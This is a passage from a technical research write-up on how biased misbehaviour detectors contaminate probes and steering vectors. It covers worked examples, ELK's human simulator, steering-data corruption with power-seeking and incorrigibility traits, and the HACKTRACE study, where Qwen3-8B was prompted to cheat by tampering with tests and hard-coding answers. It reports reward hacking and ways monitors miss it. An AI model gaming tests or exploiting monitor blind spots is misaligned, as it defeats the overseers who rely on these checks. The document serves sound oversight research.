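### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 2 if the text contains a cue, such as a telltale comment, and 0 if it doesn't. The four combinations of misbehaviour and cue are equally common. The detector flags only misbehaviour that comes with the cue.

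| Kind of example | Activation | Detector's label | Score along the resulting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour with the cue | (1, 2) | Flagged | 3.33 |
| Innocent with the cue | (0, 2) | Unflagged | 2.67 |
| Misbehaviour without the cue | (1, 0) | Unflagged | 0.67 |
| Innocent without the cue | (0, 0) | Unflagged | 0 |

The mean is (1, 1) for misbehaviour and (0, 1) for innocent examples, so the true direction is (1, 0). The flagged mean is (1, 2). The unflagged mean is the average of the other three points, (1/3, 2/3). Subtracting the unflagged mean from the flagged mean gives the direction (2/3, 4/3).

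The formula gives the same answer. All flagged examples are real and a third of the unflagged ones are, so *p* = 1, *q* = 1/3 and the shrinkage factor is 2/3. The detector catches half of the real cases, so *a*₁ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. There are no false alarms, so *a*₀ = 0. The gap *g*₁ is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2), so the bias term is (0, 4/3).

The cosine between this direction and the true one is 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. The cue is unrelated to misbehaviour in the full data. The detector created the connection by flagging only the examples that contain both.

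The direction has an AUROC of 1.0 against the detector's labels, because the flagged examples score highest. Its AUROC against the true labels is 0.75, because misbehaviour without the cue scores below innocent examples with the cue. For the missed cases alone, the AUROC is 0.5, because they score above the innocent examples that lack the cue but below those that have it.

A perfect probe, which uses only the first number, would score just 0.83 on the detector's labels, because it gives the missed cases the same score as the flagged ones. If the detector's errors were random, testing probes on its labels would still rank them correctly, but here the contaminated probe ranks above the perfect one.

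The damage depends on how strongly the cue shows up in the activations. If the cue added 0.5 instead of 2, the direction would be (2/3, 1/3) and every real case would outscore every innocent one. The damage also depends on how common the cue is. If 80% of all examples contained it, the AUROC on the missed cases would fall to 0.2, a reversed ranking like those that later sections report for real probes.

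Steering with a contaminated direction changes the cue as well as the misbehaviour. Subtracting 1.5 times the direction moves an activation from (1, 2) to (0, 0), which removes both. A weaker intervention reduces both in proportion, with the cue falling by two units for every unit of misbehaviour. If the cue is a comment that admits to the hack, steering may leave some hacks in place but remove the comments that would have revealed them. The same detector would then overstate how well the steering worked.

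### When the ranking survives

Some content-dependent errors do little harm. Statisticians call the general case instance-dependent noise, and Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse it by letting both error rates vary with the activation *h*. The chance of a flag is then

TPR(*h*) × η(*h*) + FPR(*h*) × (1 − η(*h*)),

where η(*h*) is again the chance that the example is real.

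Suppose that, at any given activation, the detector mislabels real and innocent examples at the same rate, and that this rate is always below one half. Then the detector is more likely than not to flag any example that is more likely real than innocent. A sufficiently flexible classifier that predicts the flags as accurately as possible therefore also predicts the truth as accurately as possible.

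The ranking can still be wrong. If the detector mislabels one kind of example 40% of the time, an example of that kind with a 90% chance of being real has a 58% chance of being flagged. If it mislabels another kind 5% of the time, an example of that kind with a 70% chance of being real has a 68% chance of being flagged. Both chances of a flag are above one half, so accuracy does not suffer, but the example that is less likely to be real ranks higher.

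Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if errors are most common for borderline examples and become rarer as the true label becomes clearer. The proof also requires a condition on how the two error rates differ. They tested this on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, flipping more labels near the boundary between the classes. With 30% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary linear classifier labelled 94.5% of clean test images correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while the Isotron, a method that also learns the curve that turns scores into probabilities, reached 81%.

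*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a similar condition for detectors that miss real cases but raise no false alarms. If the detector is more likely to catch real cases whose features mark them more clearly as real, the ranking is preserved. Similarly, for the difference of means, if the caught cases differ from the missed ones only in lying further along the true direction, *g*₁ is parallel to that direction, and the bias term changes only the length of the difference.

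A detector that catches only extreme misbehaviour can therefore be less harmful than one that catches only misbehaviour accompanied by a certain comment, even if both miss the same number of cases. In practice these two kinds of error are hard to separate, since an LLM judge may rate a hack as blatant because the model's output explicitly mentions it.

Menon and colleagues assume that the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to less than one at every activation, so their guarantees do not cover partial detectors. In the two-dimensional example, the detector misses all misbehaviour without the cue, so its miss rate on examples without the cue is one, and their labels carry no information about whether misbehaviour occurred.

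### Logistic-regression probes

A logistic-regression probe trained on the same labels can do better or worse than the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, a straight line separates the flagged examples from the rest. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that unregularised logistic regression on such data tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the groups. Here that direction is (2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the true one. Misbehaviour without the cue now scores the same as innocent examples with it, which raises the AUROC to 0.875 against the true labels and to 0.75 on the missed cases.

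The improvement comes from the innocent examples with the cue. Logistic regression has to keep all of them on the unflagged side of the boundary, so it cannot rely on the cue alone. The difference of means only averages them in with the other unflagged examples.

Strong regularisation helps against random errors, but here it moves the probe back towards the difference of means, which has a cosine of 0.45. Both directions have an AUROC of 1.0 on the detector's labels, so researchers cannot use that score to choose how much to regularise.

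Logistic regression loses its advantage when the activations show the cue more cleanly than the misbehaviour. Suppose we add random noise with a variance of 1.75 to the first number. The expected difference of means stays the same, but the total variance becomes 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Because the axes are uncorrelated, LDA divides the difference along each axis by the variance along that axis. This gives (1/3, 4/3), which has a cosine of only 0.24 with the true direction.

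Unregularised logistic regression shifts the direction even further towards the cue. The detector never flags an example without the cue, so raising the cue's weight and lowering the constant to match always reduces the probe's loss. The probe's direction therefore tends to (0, 1), which ignores the misbehaviour. The same happens without any noise if innocent examples never contain the cue, because the cue alone then separates the two groups.

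Even milder errors can make this kind of training fail. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) study Massart noise, where the chance that a label is wrong varies between examples but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half. This kind of noise lies between random flips and corruption by an adversary.

When every label has the same chance of flipping and the classes have a clear margin between them, a suitable convex loss gives an accurate linear classifier. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no convex loss guarantees this under Massart noise, where the chance of flipping can vary between examples up to a fixed limit. For any decreasing convex loss, including the logistic loss, they construct a dataset of two points in a plane. With a limit of 10% and a margin of 0.02, a linear classifier trained with that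 loss and no constant term misclassifies half of the data.

Their own algorithm trains a series of linear classifiers, each of which labels only the examples far from its boundary. The algorithm's error rate approaches the noise limit. A partial detector violates even the Massart condition, because it mislabels every real case it does not cover.

### Why the labels cannot reveal the bias

At least three explanations fit the two-dimensional example. The first number may represent the misbehaviour, and the detector may catch it only when the cue is present. The second number may represent the misbehaviour, and the detector may catch it only when the first number is also high. Or the target behaviour may be the combination of the two, and the detector may be perfect. The true directions would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 4/3) respectively, but the activations and labels would be identical. No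 algorithm can choose between these explanations from the data, and a larger sample would not help because it would contain the same four points in the same proportions.

Errors that depend on content create an identifiability problem. Random errors involve only two unknown error rates, but when errors depend on content, each rate becomes an unknown function of the whole activation. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that this makes the problem far more complicated. Most methods avoid it by assuming that errors depend only on the true label. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this the standard assumption and adds that it has worked in practice even where error rates may vary between examples. That is less reassuring for a partial detector, whose true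 positive rate can range from one to zero.

#### Assumptions that help

Bekker and colleagues describe the problem for detectors that miss real cases but never raise false alarms. They define the propensity score of a real case as the chance that the detector catches it, given its features. If this score can take any value for any example, an unflagged example may lack the behaviour, or it may be a real case of a kind that the detector rarely catches.

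They solve this by assuming that the propensity score depends on only a few known features. If researchers know that only the cue affects whether the detector misses a case, they can split the data by the cue and treat the misses as random within each part. They still need another assumption to estimate the scores, for example that some activations occur only in real cases.

Once they have the scores, they can reweight the data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of misbehaviour with the cue and 10% without it. Each flagged example without the cue then stands for ten real cases, nine of which are in the unflagged group, so it gets a weight of 10 as a positive example and −9 as a negative one. Weighting every flagged example this way returns the flagged mean to (1, 1), the true mean for misbehaviour.

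Reweighting cannot repair the original example. The detector in that example misses all misbehaviour that lacks the cue, so the flagged group contains no such cases to upweight.

Other methods rely on different assumptions:

- Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar examples have similar error rates.
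- *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves that the error rates are identifiable if researchers can isolate the part of the input that drives the errors.
- Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the labels are enough if the chance of being real and the chance of being caught both follow logistic curves with different parameters. The chance of a flag is the product of the two curves, so researchers still need outside knowledge to say which curve describes the behaviour and which describes the detector.

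Any method that models the detector's errors from activations also assumes that the activations contain whatever causes those errors. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that labelling may depend on variables missing from the data. For instance, a judge that reads a whole transcript may react to something that the activations at one layer don't contain.

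#### Reliable labels

A few trustworthy labels can replace some of these assumptions. *InstanT* (2023) argues that more than three correctly labelled examples per class make instance-dependent error rates identifiable. However, its theorem requires the noisy label to be informative at every point, and a partial detector's labels are uninformative for the cases it never catches. Researchers especially need reliable labels for those cases.

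Finding the missed cases requires searching the unflagged group. In the two-dimensional example, one in three of that group is a missed case. For the cautious detector it is one in 28, so finding 50 missed cases would require checking about 1,400 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts.

Even with a smaller sample, the previous section's check on the measured AUROC can reveal that the detector's errors are not random. In the two-dimensional example, random errors would limit any probe to a measured AUROC of 0.83, but the contaminated direction reaches 1.0.

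### Predicting the labeller

Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) makes a related argument. The goal of ELK is to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans watch the video and provide the answers used to train the reporter.

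The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts the AI's knowledge into an answer. A human simulator works out what the camera shows and answers as a human viewer would. The two agree as long as the video is reliable. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a false picture in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator that it is safe.

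A probe is a very simple reporter whose training labels come from a detector instead of a human. In the two-dimensional example, the rule "misbehaviour with the cue" matches all the training labels, while the rule "misbehaviour" matches only three quarters of them. Training the probe to match the labels therefore favours the rule that predicts the detector's output.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If an evaluator makes errors during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. Purely random errors do not have this effect, because a model cannot predict them.

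A second theorem covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. If all the labels are correct, "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers throughout training. The answers differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and training doesn't determine which question the model will answer there. A model trained on perfect labels may therefore still simulate the evaluator, whereas predictable mistakes in the labels make this certain.

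The Alignment Research Center invited proposals for favouring the direct translator and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of ideas. Some proposals penalised reporters for reading too many of the AI's activations, in the hope that a human simulator would need more of them to reconstruct what the camera shows. But predicting what a human will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. The same objection applies to a probe limited to a few activations, since a telltale comment may be easier to locate than the hack itself. The Center suspects that better data alone will not solve the problem, and that training will have to take the model's internal structure into account.

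These are worst-case arguments, and the Center acknowledges that such situations may not arise in practice. The second theorem also assumes that training does not favour any particular model among those that perform equally well. Training a linear probe does favour some, because the probe can compute only a weighted sum of the activations. If a model represents the truth more simply than it represents the evaluator's opinion, a probe may learn the truth first.

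Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, provide some evidence for this. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, where the model's answer matches the correct one, and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The average AUROC for the correct answer was 0.72 for difference-of-means probes, 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.67 for LDA, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output. Probes on middle layers mostly predicted the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

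All of these probes were trained on correct labels, so predicting the truth did not worsen their fit. A detector with predictable errors is a harder test, because a probe that predicts the truth then fits the training labels less well than one that predicts the detector's output.

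## Experiments that corrupt the training data on purpose

Researchers can test the theory by corrupting a known share of trusted labels and measuring how the direction or probe changes. For random errors, the results match the predictions: steering vectors still work with a moderate share of errors and mainly get shorter. If the corrupted examples all express some other behaviour, the vector also turns towards that behaviour. A more careful averaging method undoes much of the damage, but it can make the vector worse when the two behaviours are similar.

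### Three ways to corrupt a steering vector

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used three open, instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They took six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which were coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals). For each behaviour, they computed the difference-of-means direction from 800 contrastive pairs and used another 200 as two-option test questions. A model gives each option a logit, a raw score that is converted into a probability. The main measure is the average gap between the logit of the option that shows the behaviour and the logit of the option that doesn't.

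They first tried multipliers between −2 and 2 on the clean vector and chose the largest one at which the effect was still growing. They then corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs, with three runs for each setting, and used the same multiplier for all the corrupted vectors.

In one version of the experiment, some pairs were replaced with strings of random characters, matched in length to the real data. Steering hardly weakened for most behaviours, even with 40% of the pairs replaced.

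Another version of the experiment swapped the positive and negative answers in some of the pairs. Steering mostly kept working until about 20% of the pairs were swapped, then got much worse for most behaviours.

The last type of corruption, replacing some of the target behaviour's pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviours, had the strongest effect. When the injected behaviour's vector pointed roughly opposite to the target's, as with coordination with other AIs and incorrigibility on Llama (cosine similarity −0.67), steering towards the target weakened and the injected behaviour became stronger. When the two vectors were similar, as with coordination and power seeking (0.80), the changes were smaller and less consistent. In several of these cases the injected pairs improved steering towards the target, but they still pushed the model towards the injected behaviour.

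Most results were similar on Mistral and OLMo, but in a few cases the injected pairs weakened the target behaviour without strengthening the injected one. Two other measures, the share of questions on which the model chose the behaviour's option and an LLM judge's ratings of free-form answers, were noisier but mostly agreed with the main score.

Corruption also had little effect on scores on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 general-knowledge questions. A lab that checked only the target behaviour and general ability could therefore miss a modest injection. Anderson and colleagues treat this mainly as a security risk, because someone who can edit a steering dataset could add an unwanted trait. A judge that confuses two traits could cause the same problem by accident.

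### Length and angle

The theory predicts that swapping a fraction *e* of the pairs leaves the expected vector's direction unchanged and multiplies its length by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. Anderson and colleagues measured each corrupted vector's cosine with the clean vector and its length along the clean direction. Swapping had little effect on the cosine but greatly reduced the length.

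The factor 1 − 2*e* follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it as an average over random choices of which pairs to swap. The experiment instead shows how far a particular choice of pairs strays from the average, and how the model responds to a shorter vector. For *n* pairs, the tilt away from the clean vector is roughly

tan θ ≈ 2*R*√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*) / (1 − 2*e*),

where *R* is the typical distance of one pair's difference from the mean difference, divided by the length of the mean difference. If *R* is 2, swapping 20% of 800 pairs tilts the vector by about 5 degrees, and swapping 40% tilts it by about 19 degrees. With 8,068 pairs, the tilt at 40% would be only 6 degrees, but the vector would still lose 80% of its length.

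Anderson and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with 8,068 training pairs. The results varied less between runs, but corrupting the data did about as much damage as before. More data reduces how far the direction randomly tilts, but doesn't restore the length it lost.

Replacing a fraction *e* of the pairs with random text also shortens the vector. If the random strings on the two sides come from the same distribution, they cancel out on average, and the vector keeps 1 − *e* of its original length. Replacing 40% of the pairs should therefore shorten it as much as swapping 20% of them. This fits the finding that steering tolerated twice as many random pairs as swapped ones.

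The same reasoning applies to injected behaviours. If the target's vector and the injected behaviour's vector are equally long and have a cosine of *c*, the mixture's length along the target direction is 1 − *e*(1 − *c*) times the original. Swapping is the case where *c* is −1. The table gives the predictions, without sampling noise, for two of the behaviour pairs that Anderson and colleagues used.

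| Corruption | Length along the true direction, 20% corrupted | Length along the true direction, 40% corrupted | Angle, 20% corrupted | Angle, 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0° | 0° |
| Swapped labels | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0° | 0° |
| Opposing behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13° | 42° |
| Similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 7° | 15° |

The last row explains why similar behaviours did little harm to steering towards the target. For the opposing behaviour, swapping should leave less of the target direction than injection does, but Anderson and colleagues found injection more damaging overall. Either the sideways part of the vector also interferes with steering, or some injected behaviours have longer vectors than the target.

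In a further experiment, Anderson and colleagues added artificial outliers directly to the activations, making up 30% of the data, to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between trials, and a small turn sometimes made steering stronger. They conclude that steering works within a cone around the clean direction.

The coordination and incorrigibility vectors have a cosine of −0.67, so the clean coordination vector pushes against incorrigibility. If the two vectors are equally long, replacing 20% of the coordination pairs with incorrigibility pairs halves this push, and replacing 40% removes it. At least some of the apparent increase in incorrigibility therefore comes from losing the clean vector's suppressing effect.

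The damage from swapping depends heavily on keeping the multiplier fixed. A researcher could recover most of the steering effect by making the multiplier 1.7 times as large at 20% corruption, or five times as large at 40%. Anderson and colleagues note that such retuning would make steering almost immune to this kind of corruption. Their threshold of about 20% therefore applies to vectors used at a preset strength. Retuning helps less against an injected behaviour, because a larger multiplier also amplifies the unwanted part of the vector.

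### Averaging with fewer outliers

A difference of means consists of two averages, so a method for averaging contaminated data could protect it. Statisticians call such a method a robust mean estimator. The one that worked best for Anderson and colleagues comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It processes the positive and negative examples separately, in three steps:

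1. Estimate a rough centre from part of the group. Split that part into chunks, average each chunk, then take the median of the chunk averages separately for each number in the activation.
2. Measure how far the other examples lie from this centre and discard the farthest ones.
3. Add the remaining examples' deviations from the rough centre, divide by the size of the whole group, and add the result to the rough centre.

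A simpler version of the last step discards outliers and averages the remaining examples. If the rough centre is 2 and the examples are at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, it discards the 12 and returns 2, whereas the plain average of all five is 4.

Anderson and colleagues took their settings from *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025), which compared many such estimators. The method computes a rough centre from half of the group, split into ten chunks, and discards as many examples as the user expects to be corrupted. For 800 examples and an expected corruption rate of 20%, it discards the 160 farthest from that centre. Someone working with a detector of unknown accuracy has to guess this rate. On clean synthetic data, Anderson and Phillips found that a high guess made the estimate noticeably worse, because the method discarded good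 examples.

The robust mean had almost no effect on uncorrupted steering data. With random text, it matched the clean vector's performance up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close to the clean vector's performance except at 40% corruption. It did so mainly by restoring the vector's length, since its angle was about the same as the uncorrected vector's. It also removed most of the effect of injecting an opposing behaviour.

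The trouble at 40% has a geometric explanation. If a fraction *e* of the labels are swapped, the centre of the positive group shifts *e* of the way towards the negative group. The expected position of a correctly labelled example is then *e* times the gap between the groups from the new centre, and that of a swapped example is 1 − *e* times the gap. If examples scatter equally in both groups, the average squared distances differ by (1 − *e*)² − *e*², or 1 − 2*e*, times the squared gap. The same factor of 1 − 2*e* shortens the vector and weakens the signal that the estimator uses to find the swapped examples.

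#### Discarding the wrong examples

When Anderson and colleagues injected power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the estimator treated the wealth-seeking examples as the outliers. The resulting vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the uncorrected vector was. The algorithm keeps the examples near the centre and has no information about which behaviour the researchers want. If two behaviours have similar means, it tends to discard the more scattered examples, which may be the genuine ones.

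Anderson and Phillips saw a similar failure in synthetic data. They placed a tight cluster of outliers about as far from the true mean as a typical good example. At high corruption levels, the Lee-Valiant method seemed to do worse than the plain average, perhaps because it discarded good examples.

#### Why other estimators found nothing

Most of the other robust estimators gave nearly the same steering performance as the plain average. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, looks for directions in which the data vary more than expected and removes examples that are extreme along them. It often found no outliers in the steering data. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations violate the method's assumption of Gaussian data, and that having more dimensions than examples makes the problem worse.

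With so few examples, chance alone makes some directions look unusually variable. Anderson and Phillips therefore adapted the method to look for outliers only if the largest variance exceeds

(1 + √(*d*/*n*) + 10/√*n*)²

times the normal variance, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of examples. For 800 examples with 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 13 times the normal variance. A good deal of corruption can go unnoticed below it.

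Anderson and colleagues also tried computing the difference within each pair and then taking a robust mean of those differences. This gave no consistent improvement and usually removed less of the corruption.

It is hard to predict which estimator will suit a given dataset. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and mixed their activations with those of sentences about fields of study. Quantum entropy scoring almost perfectly recovered the mean of the farmland activations in all four language models tested, and the Lee-Valiant method did nearly as well in three of them. The Lee-Valiant method did worse on images of cats contaminated with dogs, and on lists of pleasant words contaminated with unpleasant ones.

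The case for using the method on steering data is experimental, because Lee and Valiant's mathematical guarantee does not cover such data. Their theorem assumes independent samples from a single distribution, with no corrupted examples, and its constants require tens of billions of samples even under its most lenient settings.

### Flipping the labels of probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar test on probes, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and identifying whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained the probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B, with at most 1,024 examples per task in the standard setting. They flipped training labels at random, at 11 rates from 0% to 50%, and left the test labels unchanged.

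The main question was whether sparse autoencoders would help. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The probe used the 128 features, out of about 16,000, whose average values differed most between the two classes. If these features correspond to meaningful concepts, the probe might be less likely to fit random mistakes.

The sparse-autoencoder probe did not perform meaningfully better on average than logistic regression on the ordinary activations at any noise level, and logistic regression did better when averaged across datasets. The logistic-regression probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, which the theory suggests provides some protection against random flips.

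#### Choosing a method with corrupted labels

In most of their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used held-out validation data to choose the best of several methods for each task. In the label-noise test, the validation labels were corrupted too, so they compared two methods fixed in advance. They reason that a practitioner with corrupted labels would probably use whichever method had worked best in other settings.

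Random errors in validation labels shrink the measured gaps between probes but leave their expected ranking unchanged. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, flipping 40% of the labels reduces a true AUROC gap of 0.05 to 0.01, which sampling noise can easily hide. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which probe is better.

#### Mistakes already in a dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues also found label errors already present in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. By this standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. When CoLA's creators checked the labels with native speakers, they found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the language models' own errors.

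The researchers then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority votes. Logistic regression, the 128-feature probe and a classifier based on a single feature were each about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences mislabelled in CoLA, the single-feature classifier did best and logistic regression did worst.

Since overall accuracy was about equal, the single-feature classifier must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences. Restricting a probe to one feature can stop it from learning the labellers' mistakes, but the probe may also fail to learn some of what they got right.

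### How planted errors differ from a detector's errors

Planting errors lets researchers control how much corruption they add and compare the corrupted vector with the clean one. But it means treating the original data as correct. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, any confounder in the original pairs, such as a difference in tone between the two kinds of answer, would be part of the clean vector, so a corrupted vector that preserved it would still appear accurate.

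Randomly flipping labels tests only the most benign kind of detector error. Injecting another behaviour into the data more closely imitates a detector with a systematic bias, because the errors share a direction. An example of such a detector is a judge that rates wealth seeking instead of power seeking on some prompts.

A detector that catches only some kinds of misbehaviour leaves the other kinds in the unflagged group. Anderson and colleagues did not reproduce this problem, because they replaced both answers in each injected pair. Their positive group lost examples at random, and no real cases of the target behaviour entered the negative group.

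Robust estimators of the mean can discard examples that don't belong, but they cannot restore missing ones. Anderson and Phillips tested this on Gaussian data by removing the most extreme points in one direction. None of the robust estimators they tested beat the plain average of the remaining points, and in most settings none matched the average of the full data.

When misbehaviour is rare, most of the bias arises because the flagged group lacks the cases the detector missed. For the cautious detector that catches only hacks with a telltale comment, the gap between caught and missed cases has a weight of 0.71. Removing every missed case from the unflagged group would reduce that weight only to 0.70, because every hack in the flagged group would still have the comment.

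Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared random label errors with errors that depend on an example's content in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Their dataset contains 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents, with up to six human annotations per answer. They created four corrupted sets of labels, some with random errors and others with content-dependent errors. The content-dependent errors significantly reduced the performance of hallucination detectors trained on them, while the random errors did not. The detectors included fine-tuned language models, which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe, so the effect on probes may be smaller.

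Chen and colleagues also found evidence that artificial examples can be easier to recognise than natural ones. A fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 score of 99.6% on a benchmark in which a model had hallucinated on request, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of natural hallucinations. Planted label errors may similarly be easier for a robust estimator to find than a real detector's errors.

Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on labels from two different labellers, which doesn't require planting errors. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether Llama 3.1-8B's answers are correct. One set of training labels came from AlignScore, which automatically measures how well an answer agrees with a reference text, and the other came from an LLM judge. For long answers, probes trained on the judge's labels performed close to chance when tested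 against AlignScore's labels, but better when tested against the judge's. This comparison cannot show which labeller was more accurate without a set of trusted labels.

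## Probes trained on detectors that miss part of the behaviour

A probe trained on a partial detector's labels can do worse than guessing on the cases the detector misses. In the largest study of this, probes trained only on successful hacks detected such hacks well but scored failed attempts as less likely to be hacks than honest work. The problem was much smaller where the missed cases resembled the caught ones. Researchers often can't tell which cases a deception detector misses, because they disagree about the correct labels.

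### Attempts and successes in HACKTRACE

For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B working on programming-contest problems. Over up to three turns, the model writes a program, sees the results of the visible tests and may revise its work. Twelve hidden tests per problem check whether the program really solves it. The model can rewrite the test file as well as the program in the editable version of the task, but only the program in the read-only version. The prompts for both versions invited cheating and told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY".

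GPT-5.4 judged most transcripts using the original and final files and the test results. It checked for four kinds of shortcut: tampering with the tests, printing hard-coded answers, adding special cases for the visible inputs, and bypassing the evaluation, for instance by exiting early.

The researchers built two labels from these judgements. The attempt label is positive whenever the final files contain a shortcut. The success label also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. If the model deletes one failing test but still fails another, the transcript is an attempt but not a success.

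If the target behaviour is any attempt to cheat, the success label is a partial detector. It raises no false alarms, but it catches 294 of 11,003 attempts (2.7%) in the editable training data and 12,039 of 15,326 (79%) in the read-only data.

If the misses were random, even the editable labels would give a good direction. All the flags are correct and only 19% of the unflagged transcripts contain attempts, so the shrinkage factor is 0.81.

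Jiang and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on each label, using both versions of the task. One combines logistic regressions on averaged and last-token activations from 22 layers. Another, MultiMax, scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. For a third, they ran the model again over the finished files and read the new activations. For the self-report probe, they showed the model the files, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the fixed answer "Yes", and read the activation at the last token.

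The table gives AUROCs for the editable version, computed separately for each problem and then averaged. Recognising which problems are easy to cheat on therefore does not raise a probe's score.

| Probe | Trained and tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained and tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
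| Second pass over the files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Self-report | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

Three of the four probes trained on successes rank attempts below honest transcripts. Text-only classifiers have the same problem, so it comes from the labels rather than from the use of activations. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.946 on attempts when trained on attempts, but 0.331 when trained on successes.

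The last column is based on only 333 successes in the test set, 80% of them on three problems. It still helps to show that the misses are not random. If they were, even a perfect probe for attempts could reach an AUROC of only 0.93 on the success labels across all editable test transcripts. The four success-trained probes reach 0.97 to 0.996, so their scores must depend on something that distinguishes successes from failed attempts. Some of the excess over 0.93 may come from features of the three problems with the most successes.

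### How the ranking reverses

A small example shows how a probe can score failed attempts below honest work. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the transcript contains a shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures how much the program looks like a working solution. Successful shortcuts are at (1, 3), honest programs that pass at (0, 3), honest programs that fail at (0, 2) and failed attempts at (1, 0). The unflagged group is 19% failed attempts, 17% honest passes and 64% honest failures, roughly as in the editable data.

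The flagged mean is (1, 3) and the unflagged mean is (0.19, 1.79), so the difference-of-means direction is (0.81, 1.21). Leaving the failed attempts out of the unflagged group changes the direction to (1, 0.79).

| Kind of transcript | Score with failed attempts labelled innocent | Score with failed attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Successful shortcut | 4.44 | 3.37 |
| Honest pass | 3.63 | 2.37 |
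| Honest failure | 2.42 | 1.58 |
| Failed attempt | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The appearance of working code has the same role here as the cue in the earlier two-dimensional example. Failed attempts score lowest because they look least like working code, and excluding them narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The assumption that they look least like working code is realistic, because in about 30% of the editable attempts the model emptied or gutted the test file and wrote no program.

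In this simplified example, a logistic-regression probe would rank the failed attempts above the honest failures. The real probes, also trained with a logistic loss, ranked the honest failures higher. This can happen when activations represent the confounder more clearly than the misbehaviour.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the possibility that the probes had seen too few examples of tampering. In the main comparison, 97.6% of the successes in the training data came from the read-only version, where tampering with tests is impossible. They retrained two of the probes on editable transcripts alone. When trained on the 294 successes, the averaged-activation probe scored 0.44 on attempts and the self-report probe scored 0.18. When trained on 294 attempts from the same problems, they scored 0.94 and 0.99. A few hundred positive examples were therefore enough when they were ordinary attempts,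 but not when they were all successes.

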